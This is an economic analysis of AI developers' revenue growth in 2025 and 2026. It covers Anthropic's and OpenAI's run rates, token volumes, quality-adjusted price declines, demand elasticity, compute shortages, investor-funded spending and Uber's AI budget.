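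The run rates show a sharper slowdown within the quarter. Anthropic's run rate reportedly reached $65 billion at the end of July and was about $71 billion at the end of September, a rise of 9% in two months, or a doubling time of almost 16 months. The quarter's recognised revenue, equivalent to about $67 billion a year, is consistent with this. For revenue to total that much, the run rate must have been near $67 billion for most of the summer, and most of the growth since the second quarter must have come before August.

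Anthropic's run rate then rose 14% in a month, to $81 billion by the end of October. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) calls the surge startling but notes a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply. At October's rate, the run rate would double in 5.3 months. The doubling time for July to October was about nine and a half months, so growth had only partly recovered.

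There are several possible explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's models had become less attractive in practice than its rivals' models. Users disliked three successive versions of Opus, Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Price cuts may also have contributed. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

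The price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Adding back $600 million would raise Anthropic's growth from 47% to 52%, still far below 144%. OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to nearly 50% in the same quarter. A summer lull might have kept it from rising further, but is very unlikely to be the main reason the two companies' growth rates moved in opposite directions.

Stronger competition fits that pattern much better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's renewed momentum to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate customers' work. But OpenAI's gain was too small to account for all of Anthropic's slowdown. If OpenAI had grown by 18% again, its revenue would have been about $2.1 billion lower. Even if all of that revenue had come from Anthropic, Anthropic would have grown by only 65% without the loss.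 The two companies' combined growth also fell, from 75% to 48%. Some of the slowdown must therefore have come from other rivals or from weaker growth in the overall market, and Anthropic's second quarter was so exceptional that some slowing was likely anyway.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's rebound came mostly from sales to businesses. 杨 reports that enterprise sales doubled from the second quarter to the third while consumer sales grew 20%, and that each now provides half of revenue. Enterprise sales therefore rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, which accounted for three-quarters of the company's growth that quarter.

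The rebound then stopped. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini summarises. The shortfall matches OpenAI's forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year, because a steady climb from $50 billion to $70 billion would have passed $62.5 billion at the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% below that.

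The *Journal*'s anonymous sources blame the flat run rate on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and Landymore adds that customers have not increased their spending. The model can be only part of the reason, because OpenAI released it in mid-November, when the run rate had already been flat for about six weeks. Some customers may have been waiting for it, but competition from Anthropic and Google seems a more likely cause of the lack of growth in those weeks.

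With OpenAI at $50 billion, the combined run rate at the end of October was about $131 billion. It had grown by about a quarter since mid-August, a rate at which it would double every seven to eight months. Over the first ten months of 2026 the doubling time was 4.7 months, still shorter than in 2025. In August, You and Bye had already noticed a possible slowdown. The combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter, from $30 billion to $55 billion, then took around four months to double again. They warned against taking these calculations literally, because the dates and amounts in the underlying reports are uncertain. The slower growth since mid-August strengthens the evidence for a slowdown.

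### Better models or diffusion

You and Bye ask how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from diffusion. The answer affects how long the growth will last, because diffusion slows considerably after a few years, when most of the likely customers have already adopted a technology, while growth from better models can last as long as the models keep improving. These effects are hard to separate because a better model may attract new customers for years after its release.

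Diffusion usually follows an S-curve. Sales rise slowly, then quickly, then level off as the market fills up. A common equation for it is

R(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where R is revenue, K is the most that the market will ever pay, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date when revenue reaches half of K. The percentage growth rate at any moment is r(1 − R/K). It is highest at the start, has halved by t₀ and then falls towards zero. On a single curve of this kind, percentage growth can never speed up.

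Growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic sped up for two years, from 3.1-fold to 4.7-fold to 7.5-fold. You and Bye suggest that this reflects a series of S-curves, each starting when models cross a threshold of usefulness. One unchanging product spreading along a single S-curve cannot produce that acceleration. GPT-3 was a niche product, and OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was reportedly $28 million. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's revenue run rate to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents appear to have started another curve around the end of 2025.

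A sum of S-curves can look like steady exponential growth over a long period and still include long pauses. Suppose one use of AI has levelled off at $10 billion a year and another, with a potential market of $100 billion, has so far reached $1 billion. If the second use doubles, total revenue rises only from $11 billion to $12 billion. Three more doublings take the second use to $16 billion and the total to $26 billion, and by then the total is growing fast. The slowdown since August could be a pause of this kind or the start of a lasting decline, and it is impossible to tell which from revenue figures alone until a new curve appears. You and Bye name two candidates for the next threshold: agents that can take on large projects, and the broad automation of office work outside programming.

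A company could start a new curve without a better model by building a more convenient product around an existing one. Extra computing capacity could also allow it to serve customers it had previously turned away. The acceleration therefore shows that something besides ordinary diffusion contributed to growth, but not that better models caused all of the acceleration.

One way to estimate the contribution of model progress is to assume that models stopped improving at the start of 2025, when the combined run rate was $6.5 billion. A generous assumption is that diffusion alone would have sustained 2024's growth rate of 3.1-fold a year, even though models improved during 2024 too. The run rate would then have reached about $20 billion at the start of 2026 and $41 billion in mid-August, more than 60% below the actual $105 billion.

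You and Bye's own view of a freeze in progress gives an even lower figure. They expect that if combined revenue passes $300 billion and capabilities then stop improving, AI will still eventually be a trillion-dollar industry, which is a little over three times the revenue at the time of the freeze. The trillion dollars covers the whole industry, so the ratio for OpenAI and Anthropic alone should be lower. Applying the full ratio to their revenue in early 2025 gives a ceiling of about $22 billion, which the two companies passed before the end of that year. The ratio is a judgement about the future, but both calculations suggest that most of the 2026 revenue depended on models and products that did not exist at the start of 2025.

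The proportions are different for growth rates. In the first calculation, diffusion would have multiplied revenue by 6.3, and everything else would have multiplied it by a further 2.6. Diffusion therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and so about two-thirds of the doublings. Most of the dollars could still depend on recent progress.

Anthropic's customer data fit a mixture of the two. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew just over twelvefold in a year. If the two figures cover comparable customers and periods, new customers account for only about a quarter of current revenue. This is evidence against the simplest form of diffusion, in which growth comes from signing up more firms. But existing customers may be spending more because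 more of their employees use the same tool, which is also diffusion, or because a better model can do work that the old one could not.

The companies' weak quarters show how quickly relative model quality affects sales. Anthropic's sales slowed when customers preferred OpenAI's new models, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's rebound partly to demand for those models. This is good evidence that customers notice differences between models, but a poor basis for predicting sales if all models stopped improving at once, because customers would then have no better model to switch to.

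The combined revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly halved in the second half of 2026 from its pace early in the year, but benchmark progress did not slow. In METR's November update, the length of tasks that models could complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months. If revenue followed capability closely, its growth should have stayed near the earlier pace. A delay could explain the difference, since firms may not yet have found uses for agents that can work on week-long tasks. In that case, revenue growth should pick up again during 2027, even if the models do not improve further.

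## Token volumes and falling prices

Revenue is price times quantity, and in AI both are changing fast. The slower revenue growth since August could mean that use of AI is growing more slowly, or just that AI has become cheaper. Token counts measure use regardless of price, and several companies publish them.

### How many tokens models process

Google has published the largest totals. According to its *Q3 earnings call*, its models were processing 980 trillion tokens a month across all its products in July 2025 and more than 1.3 quadrillion in October. Google described this as more than twentyfold growth in a year, which implies a doubling time of under three months. But the total rose by only about a third between July and October, a doubling time of about seven months, so most of the year's growth came before July. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search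 ever* gives a later total of more than 3.2 quadrillion.

Much of that is text in Google's own search pages and apps, which nobody buys by the token. Google's API, through which other companies build its models into their software, is closer to a market. It processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The earlier figure is about 300 trillion tokens a month, less than a quarter of Google's total at the time. The API's volume doubled every five and a half months over the year, while the combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled about every five months. Both grew more slowly than METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days, or a little over four months.

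OpenAI said at its developer conference in October 2025 that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, up from 300 million two years earlier. That is also a doubling time of five to six months.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, is much smaller but publishes far more detail. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study of that traffic, reports that it grew from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion. By the end of 2025 OpenRouter was handling about 7 trillion tokens a week, roughly 2% of Google's rate in October. Part of the tenfold rise came from developers who switched from other services, so it probably overstates the growth of the market.

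### Why a token is a poor unit of work

Two tasks of the same size can take very different numbers of tokens. Reasoning models use many tokens on steps the user often doesn't see, and agents call a model many times during one task. XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI* reports that reasoning models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from zero to more than half. During 2025 the average request's input also quadrupled and its output tripled, mostly because of programming. If requests became about four times as long while total volume grew tenfold, the number of requests grew only about 2.5-fold.

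Much of an agent's input is repeated text. Providers store parts of earlier prompts as cached tokens, which they charge for separately and which cost very little to reread, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). If an agent keeps a 20,000-token file in its context for 30 steps, a count of all input tokens would include the file 30 times, for a total of 600,000 tokens. Employers who set token-use targets for staff inflate the count further.

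Better models can also reduce the number of tokens needed for a task. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). A customer who switched models would have done the same work with almost 90% fewer tokens. Growth in token volumes can therefore overstate or understate growth in the amount of work done. In 2025 it probably overstated it, because requests grew longer and the use of reasoning spread.

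### How fast the price of fixed performance falls

Token prices have a similar problem, because a token from a 2026 model is a better product than one from a 2023 model. Economists therefore track a quality-adjusted price, which is the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed level of performance.

Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* does this for six benchmarks. For each, it takes a well-known model's score as a threshold, lists the models that later reached it at a lower price per token, and fits a line to the logarithm of the price. These are the successive price records for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

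| Model | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

Epoch's fitted line falls by a factor of 40 a year, but the first and last prices alone give a factor of about 27. A single rate describes the prices only loosely, because they fell in jumps and nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months. More than two-fifths of the fall (on a logarithmic scale) came in the few days between the releases of Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku.

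Epoch's rates of price decline range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year across all the benchmarks and thresholds. The highest rates come from short periods. Matching GPT-4o on the science questions cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 in December, a 62-fold fall in seven months. The yearly rate assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace. Epoch doubts that the fastest declines will persist.

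The estimated rate of price decline depends almost as much on the statistical method as on the benchmark. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fitted lines in three standard ways to the cost of reaching fixed scores on Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark. The halving time was 2.43 months (about a 30-fold fall per year) assuming all the scatter was in the costs, 1.03 months (about 3,000-fold) assuming it was all in the dates, and 1.41 months (about 365-fold) assuming it was in both.

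Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid some of these problems by pricing the whole benchmark run. They multiply the number of tokens that a model used on a benchmark by the lowest price at which any provider offered that model, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. A model that charges half as much per token but writes four times as many then counts as twice as expensive. They fit

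log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and the logit stretches scores near 0 and 100% so that equal steps are more comparable. With natural logarithms, the cost of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Price points |
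|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year. They attribute the difference from Epoch's rates to counting tokens, starting later and including many more models. Customers spend most heavily on programming, but the software estimate is very uncertain, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall. Results on Aider Polyglot suggest that coding costs did fall, though that benchmark has a short history too.

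Rates of decline also vary widely around the average. On the science questions, the cost of achieving a score fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The cost of a performance level falls fastest soon after the first model reaches it, so the right rate depends on how demanding the customer's task is.

Better algorithms explain only part of the fall. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so competition keeps profit margins thin. The cost of using these models on the science questions fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware became about 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, which leaves a factor of 3.2 for better algorithms. The difference between 4.6 and 5.3 probably reflects shrinking margins on closed models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that developers can make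 a small model cheaper to run by training it for longer or on a larger model's answers. Higher training costs then offset part of the apparent saving.

Google's costs appear to have fallen at a similar rate. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the unit cost of serving its Gemini models fell 78% during 2025, according to Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI*. That is a 4.5-fold reduction, although Google did not define the unit.

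### What customers pay for the newest models

Few customers' bills fell by anything like these factors, because customers kept moving to better models. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of GPT-4-class performance fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid on OpenRouter was roughly flat in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the same months, the token-weighted median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a composite benchmark index. In a later version of the study, quoted at length in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the researchers compare this with personal computers and smartphones, where buyers also got most of the improvement as better quality rather than lower prices.

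Developers of closed models set prices in a way that encourages this. They rarely change a model's price after launch and often give its successor the same price. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. List prices within a market tier do fall, but slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (1.6-fold).

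The cost of completing a whole task with the best models has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available model on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. If token prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the cost of getting the best score rises tenfold. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

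In Gundlach and colleagues' main sample, scores on the science questions rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 when the researchers held the cost of the run fixed. A customer with a fixed budget would have seen about half the headline progress. The difference was smaller for maths and software. It disappeared when the researchers included only record-setting models, but there were just seven of those on the science questions, too few to separate the effect of time from that of spending. Benchmark trends that ignore cost may therefore overstate the progress customers can afford to use, at least until the price of each new level of performance falls.

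### What a price fall does to revenue

The effect of cheaper AI on revenue depends on how strongly buyers respond. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If ε is constant, the quantity is

Q = A × P^(−ε)

where P is the quality-adjusted price and A is the strength of demand, meaning how much people would buy at a given price. A grows when more firms adopt AI or when models become able to do new kinds of work. Revenue is price times quantity:

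R = P × Q = A × P^(1−ε)

A tenfold price fall with no change in A multiplies the quantity by 10^ε and revenue by 10^(ε−1).

| Elasticity | Quantity after a tenfold price fall | Revenue after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

Suppose demand has a price elasticity of 0.5 and customers buy 100 units of work at $1 each. If the price falls to 10 cents, they buy 316 units for $31.60, so use triples while revenue drops by about two-thirds. Each of the 216 extra units is worth between 10 cents and $1 to its buyer, since nobody bought it at the old price, and adding these values up along the demand curve gives $68. Customers therefore get $68 more value while spending $68 less, but revenue reflects only the drop in spending.

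Revenue can also rise while use falls. If a developer doubles its price and the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy 29% less but revenue rises 41%.

When the quality-adjusted price, P, is falling, revenue growth always understates growth in the quantity of work, because revenue per unit of work is the price. It also understates the growth of demand, A, if the elasticity is below 1, but overstates it if the elasticity is above 1. A better model can raise A directly and also lower P, so a revenue series mixes the two effects.

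### Measured elasticities

The best available estimates of buyers' sensitivity to price are from Demirer and colleagues, who used daily data from OpenRouter on price, speed and tokens processed. They compared providers that host the same open-weight model, where a provider's price cut changes what customers pay but not the model. Comparing prices and sales across different models would make buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are, because good models tend to be both expensive and popular.

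They ran three regressions on 32,539 observations, each covering one provider of one model on one day. Adjusting only for the date gave an elasticity of 0.55, which they consider too low for the reason above. Also allowing each model its own average level of demand raised it to 1.08. The strictest version, which allows for each model's popularity on each day and for lasting differences between its providers, gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. Across that interval, the effect of a tenfold price fall could range from halving revenue to more than tripling it.

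Even an elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for the market as a whole. If one host cuts its price by 10% and gains 11% more traffic, all of that traffic may have come from rival hosts of the same model, leaving total use unchanged. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the short-run elasticity of total demand is well below their estimates. When customers let OpenRouter choose a provider, its software does so partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers. The estimates also cover only open-weight models, which accounted for about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and large firms may respond differently.

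Day-to-day price changes reveal little about new uses. A firm will not redesign its customer service because one host became 10% cheaper this week, but it might if the price fell fiftyfold over two years. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions about automation. A firm with such costs will ignore small price changes, then adopt all at once when the expected saving is large enough, so long-run elasticity should be higher than short-run elasticity.

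Model launches provide some indirect evidence. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model well below the frontier, total use on OpenRouter seemed to grow by about as much as the new model's traffic. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. This suggests that cheap models bring in new uses, while better models at the old price mainly replace older ones. But Demirer and colleagues compared usage only in the days around each launch, and a large customer joining OpenRouter that week would produce the same pattern.

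*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a higher elasticity of 1.42, but this comes from a simulation in which the price of AI suddenly halves. The result follows from the model's assumptions and was not measured from real buyers' behavior.

Revenue growth sets a rough upper limit on the long-run elasticity. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025, while the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten. If cheaper AI had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would have been between 1.7 and 2.0. The true figure is probably lower, because more firms adopted AI and models became capable of new kinds of work in the same year.

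### The direction of the bias

The short-run evidence suggests that price cuts hold revenue down, so revenue growth understates demand growth, and the understatement could be large. If the elasticity were 0.5 and customers had received the full five- to tenfold price fall in 2025, demand would have had to grow 10- to 15-fold to produce the 4.7-fold rise in revenue. At an elasticity of 1.11, the same price fall would by itself have raised revenue by 20 to 30%, and demand would have grown a little under fourfold.

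The bias in the two companies' revenue is probably much smaller than the first of these figures implies. They earn most of their money from recent models, whose token prices have been fairly stable, and their customers have benefited from progress mainly through better answers rather than lower prices. Falling prices matter more for work that needs only older levels of performance. Much of that work has moved to cheap or open-weight models and generates little revenue for anyone. Revenue is therefore a better guide to demand for the newest capabilities than to the total useful work AI does.

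Longer reasoning has the opposite effect. If a customer's agent uses three times as many tokens to complete the same task, the developer's revenue from that task can triple while the customer gains only modestly. Using more tokens per task also raises benchmark scores, which may be part of the reason revenue and scores have grown together. If so, their similar growth rates are weaker evidence that better models create more value. Nobody has published the number of completed tasks alongside the tokens and dollars spent on them, which would be needed to measure this effect.

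Google's token counts show no sign of a general slowdown in usage growth in the third quarter of 2026. Its API volume grew by about 40% in that quarter, about the same as in the previous quarter, while growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 75% to 48%. Rijo cites Comscore data in which Gemini's share of US prompts to seven assistants rose from 17% to 30% between January and June 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. If Google's API also gained market share, its growth overstates the market's.

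## Limits on computing capacity and investor-funded demand

A developer can sell only as much AI as it has the chips to run. When chips are short, revenue and token counts measure what developers could serve, which may be less than customers wanted. But when investors' money pays for tokens that have not yet earned the buyer anything, revenue overstates what AI is worth to the people who use it.

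### What developers do when computing is short

AI developers cannot take on ten times as many users at short notice, as most software companies can, because every answer uses computing power. Lennart Heim, a researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, explains that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, developers need close to 100 times as much computing power. New supply arrives slowly, because chipmakers will not build factories without committed customers and memory plants are fully booked. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

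An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists the options for a developer without enough computing capacity: limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer capacity elsewhere, possibly at a higher price. The developer can also raise its prices or make the default model weaker. A usage limit on a flat monthly subscription reduces token use but not revenue, unless subscribers cancel. A higher price reduces token use and may raise revenue. A weaker default widens the gap between the model most people use and the settings that benchmark testers often choose. Heim thinks companies have so far preferred usage limits to higher prices, so shortages have probably held down token counts more than revenue.

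Creative Strategies' *We Do Not Have Enough Compute* describes an early case from 2025, when a craze for AI-generated images strained computing capacity. In the same week, xAI moved computing power to serving Grok 3 users, and Google did the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The shortage in spring 2026 was more serious. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude complained that they were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic made sessions use up the limits faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, it had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while developers' use of its coding assistant surged. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* adds that Amazon blamed "capacity constraints" for limiting its growth, and that OpenAI's finance chief, Friar,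 said OpenAI was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power.

These limits came when revenue was growing fastest, so demand in the spring probably grew even faster than revenue. The slowdown in the third quarter is harder to explain by a shortage, because both companies offered lower prices that quarter, and a company turning customers away has little reason to do that. However, Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term computing, so its long-term supply was probably still too small.

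### Growth in capacity and in revenue

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Calculation speed usually limits how fast a model reads a prompt. Memory speed usually limits how fast it writes an answer, because the chips must fetch the model's weights and the earlier text from memory for each new token. Epoch AI calculated the times set by these two limits and adjusted them to match 111 real test runs.

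| Length of input per request | Output tokens per second, all chips together |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The same chips produce one-fortieth as many output tokens when requests are very long, as they often are in agents' coding sessions. Epoch AI estimated that demand could be 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The world therefore had plenty of capacity for chat and search, but perhaps too little for agents working with long inputs.

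Epoch AI also estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, demand grows 2.9-fold a year relative to capacity, so customers using half of the capacity would need all of it in about eight months. The tenfold figure comes from token counts, so it probably overstates growth in the amount of work done.

In a newer Epoch AI analysis that accounts for memory and the connections between chips, Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve much more than chips' raw speed suggests. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

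| Quantity | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power, year to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 8.7 months |
| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 5.5 months |
| Quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, year to third quarter of 2026 | 5.2 | 5.0 months |

Revenue seems to have grown twice as fast as raw computing power, but only slightly faster than the capacity to run agents. The close match with agent capacity is what one would expect if capacity had been limiting sales, but it could easily be a coincidence, because the capacity figure covers the whole world and the two companies' share of it may have changed.

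Anthropic's accounts are evidence against a strict limit. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report from its prospectus that revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 14-fold from a year earlier, to $16.28 billion. The cost of serving tokens to customers rose only 2.35-fold, to $2.4 billion. Anthropic therefore earned about six times as much revenue per dollar of serving cost as a year before. Cheaper inference, better-paid work and fuller use of its chips could all have contributed.

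Over the same six months, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, four times what it spent on serving customers. It could have relaxed its usage limits by giving researchers less computing capacity. Customers faced a shortage in the spring partly because Anthropic chose to build its next model, which raises future benchmark scores, instead of selling more of the current one.

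### Models that few customers can buy

Safety restrictions can have a similar effect. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Glasswing, because of the model's hacking ability. In June 2026 it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). METR had added an early version of Mythos to its time horizons in May, so the model counted towards the benchmark trend before most customers could pay for it.

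Even a short delay may cost a lot of revenue, because models sell for only a short time. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Competition also limits how long a company can wait. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

The effect on growth rates is smaller. If time horizons doubled every 131 days and developers held back every record-setting model for two months, the best time horizon would be about 38% longer than that of the best model on sale. But a constant delay would not change the doubling time, and not every record-setting model is restricted. Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, was on general sale.

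### Where investors' money enters revenue

Suppose a start-up raises $20 million, collects $1 million a year from users of its coding app and spends $3 million a year on tokens to run it. The model developer books $3 million of annual revenue, although the users have paid only $1 million. The other $2 million comes from investors, who are betting that the app will eventually become profitable. The developer records the same revenue whether or not they are right.

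Anthropic's prospectus shows how concentrated its customers are but not how they fund their spending. In 2025, two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue, or roughly $550 million (McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest together provided about 25%, and none provided more than 10%. The failure of one heavily funded start-up would therefore hurt Anthropic less than it would have in 2025, but a general fall in venture funding could still affect many small customers at once.

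Subscriptions sold below cost are a different kind of subsidy. Heim points out that a heavy user on a flat $20 plan often uses more computing than $20 can buy. This inflates token counts more than revenue. If the developer raised the price to cover its costs, some subscribers would leave and the rest would pay more, so revenue could rise or fall. The subsidy also affects only part of sales. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use.

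Suppliers that invest in their own customers can create circular revenue. If a cloud provider invests $10 billion in a model developer, which spends it all on that provider's computers, the provider's sales rise by $10 billion without any purchase by an outside customer. The developer's revenue does not change. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, rent it computing power and resell its models, so they could create revenue this way. Anthropic says that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of one class of its non-voting shares.

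Nearly half of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and 2026 went through Amazon and Google. Most of those sales are not necessarily circular, because the cloud companies sell the models on to their own customers. Anthropic has also needed little of its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its customers have therefore paid for most of its computing, regardless of where they got the money.

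Anthropic is risking much more on future computing. It has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or up to $750 billion including chip leases, and owes much of this regardless of how much its customers use. As of June 2026, customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of its services. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need seven years to take in $475 billion of revenue, or about two and a half years if revenue doubled every year.

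Some of these commitments are less binding than they appear from the totals. InterCapital describes a contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion of computing a month until May 2029 that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Binding or not, the commitments are evidence of what Anthropic expects to sell, and customers have not yet agreed to buy it.

### Employers who rewarded token use

A profitable company can also buy tokens that do not earn a return. Uber is the best-known example. In an April 2026 interview in The Information, its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that coding tools had used up the company's AI budget for the year within a few months, and that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (Bratton, 2026) reported the interview and added that Uber, like several other companies, had leader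 boards ranking engineers by how much AI they used.

Later accounts put the time at four months. In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026) that it was very hard to connect rising use of Claude Code with more useful features for consumers. Uber then limited employees to $1,500 worth of tokens a month for agentic coding software, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*.

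Uber published its own figures in August. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, breaks the bill into six factors:

total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

Growth in the first two factors means that more people use AI or use it more often. Growth in the next three may only mean that agents work wastefully. In one of Uber's tests, an agent used about 1.4 million tokens to read 50 rows of a wide database table directly, and the developer would have charged for all of them. The same query used 900 tokens when a short program handled the data and returned a summary.

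From February to August 2026, weekly users of AI agents at Uber grew sevenfold and weekly requests grew 9.4-fold, while total AI spending had been roughly stable since April. With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, reports that Neppalli Naga took this as a sign that "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, was ending.

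Uber's wasteful use therefore inflated developers' revenue early in the year, and its savings then held revenue down while its use was still growing. If many customers did the same, that would help explain the slower revenue growth in the summer. Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* concludes more pessimistically from the slowing growth in token spending that demand for computing may be unlimited only when computing is effectively free. Uber's demand, however, kept growing while its spending was flat.

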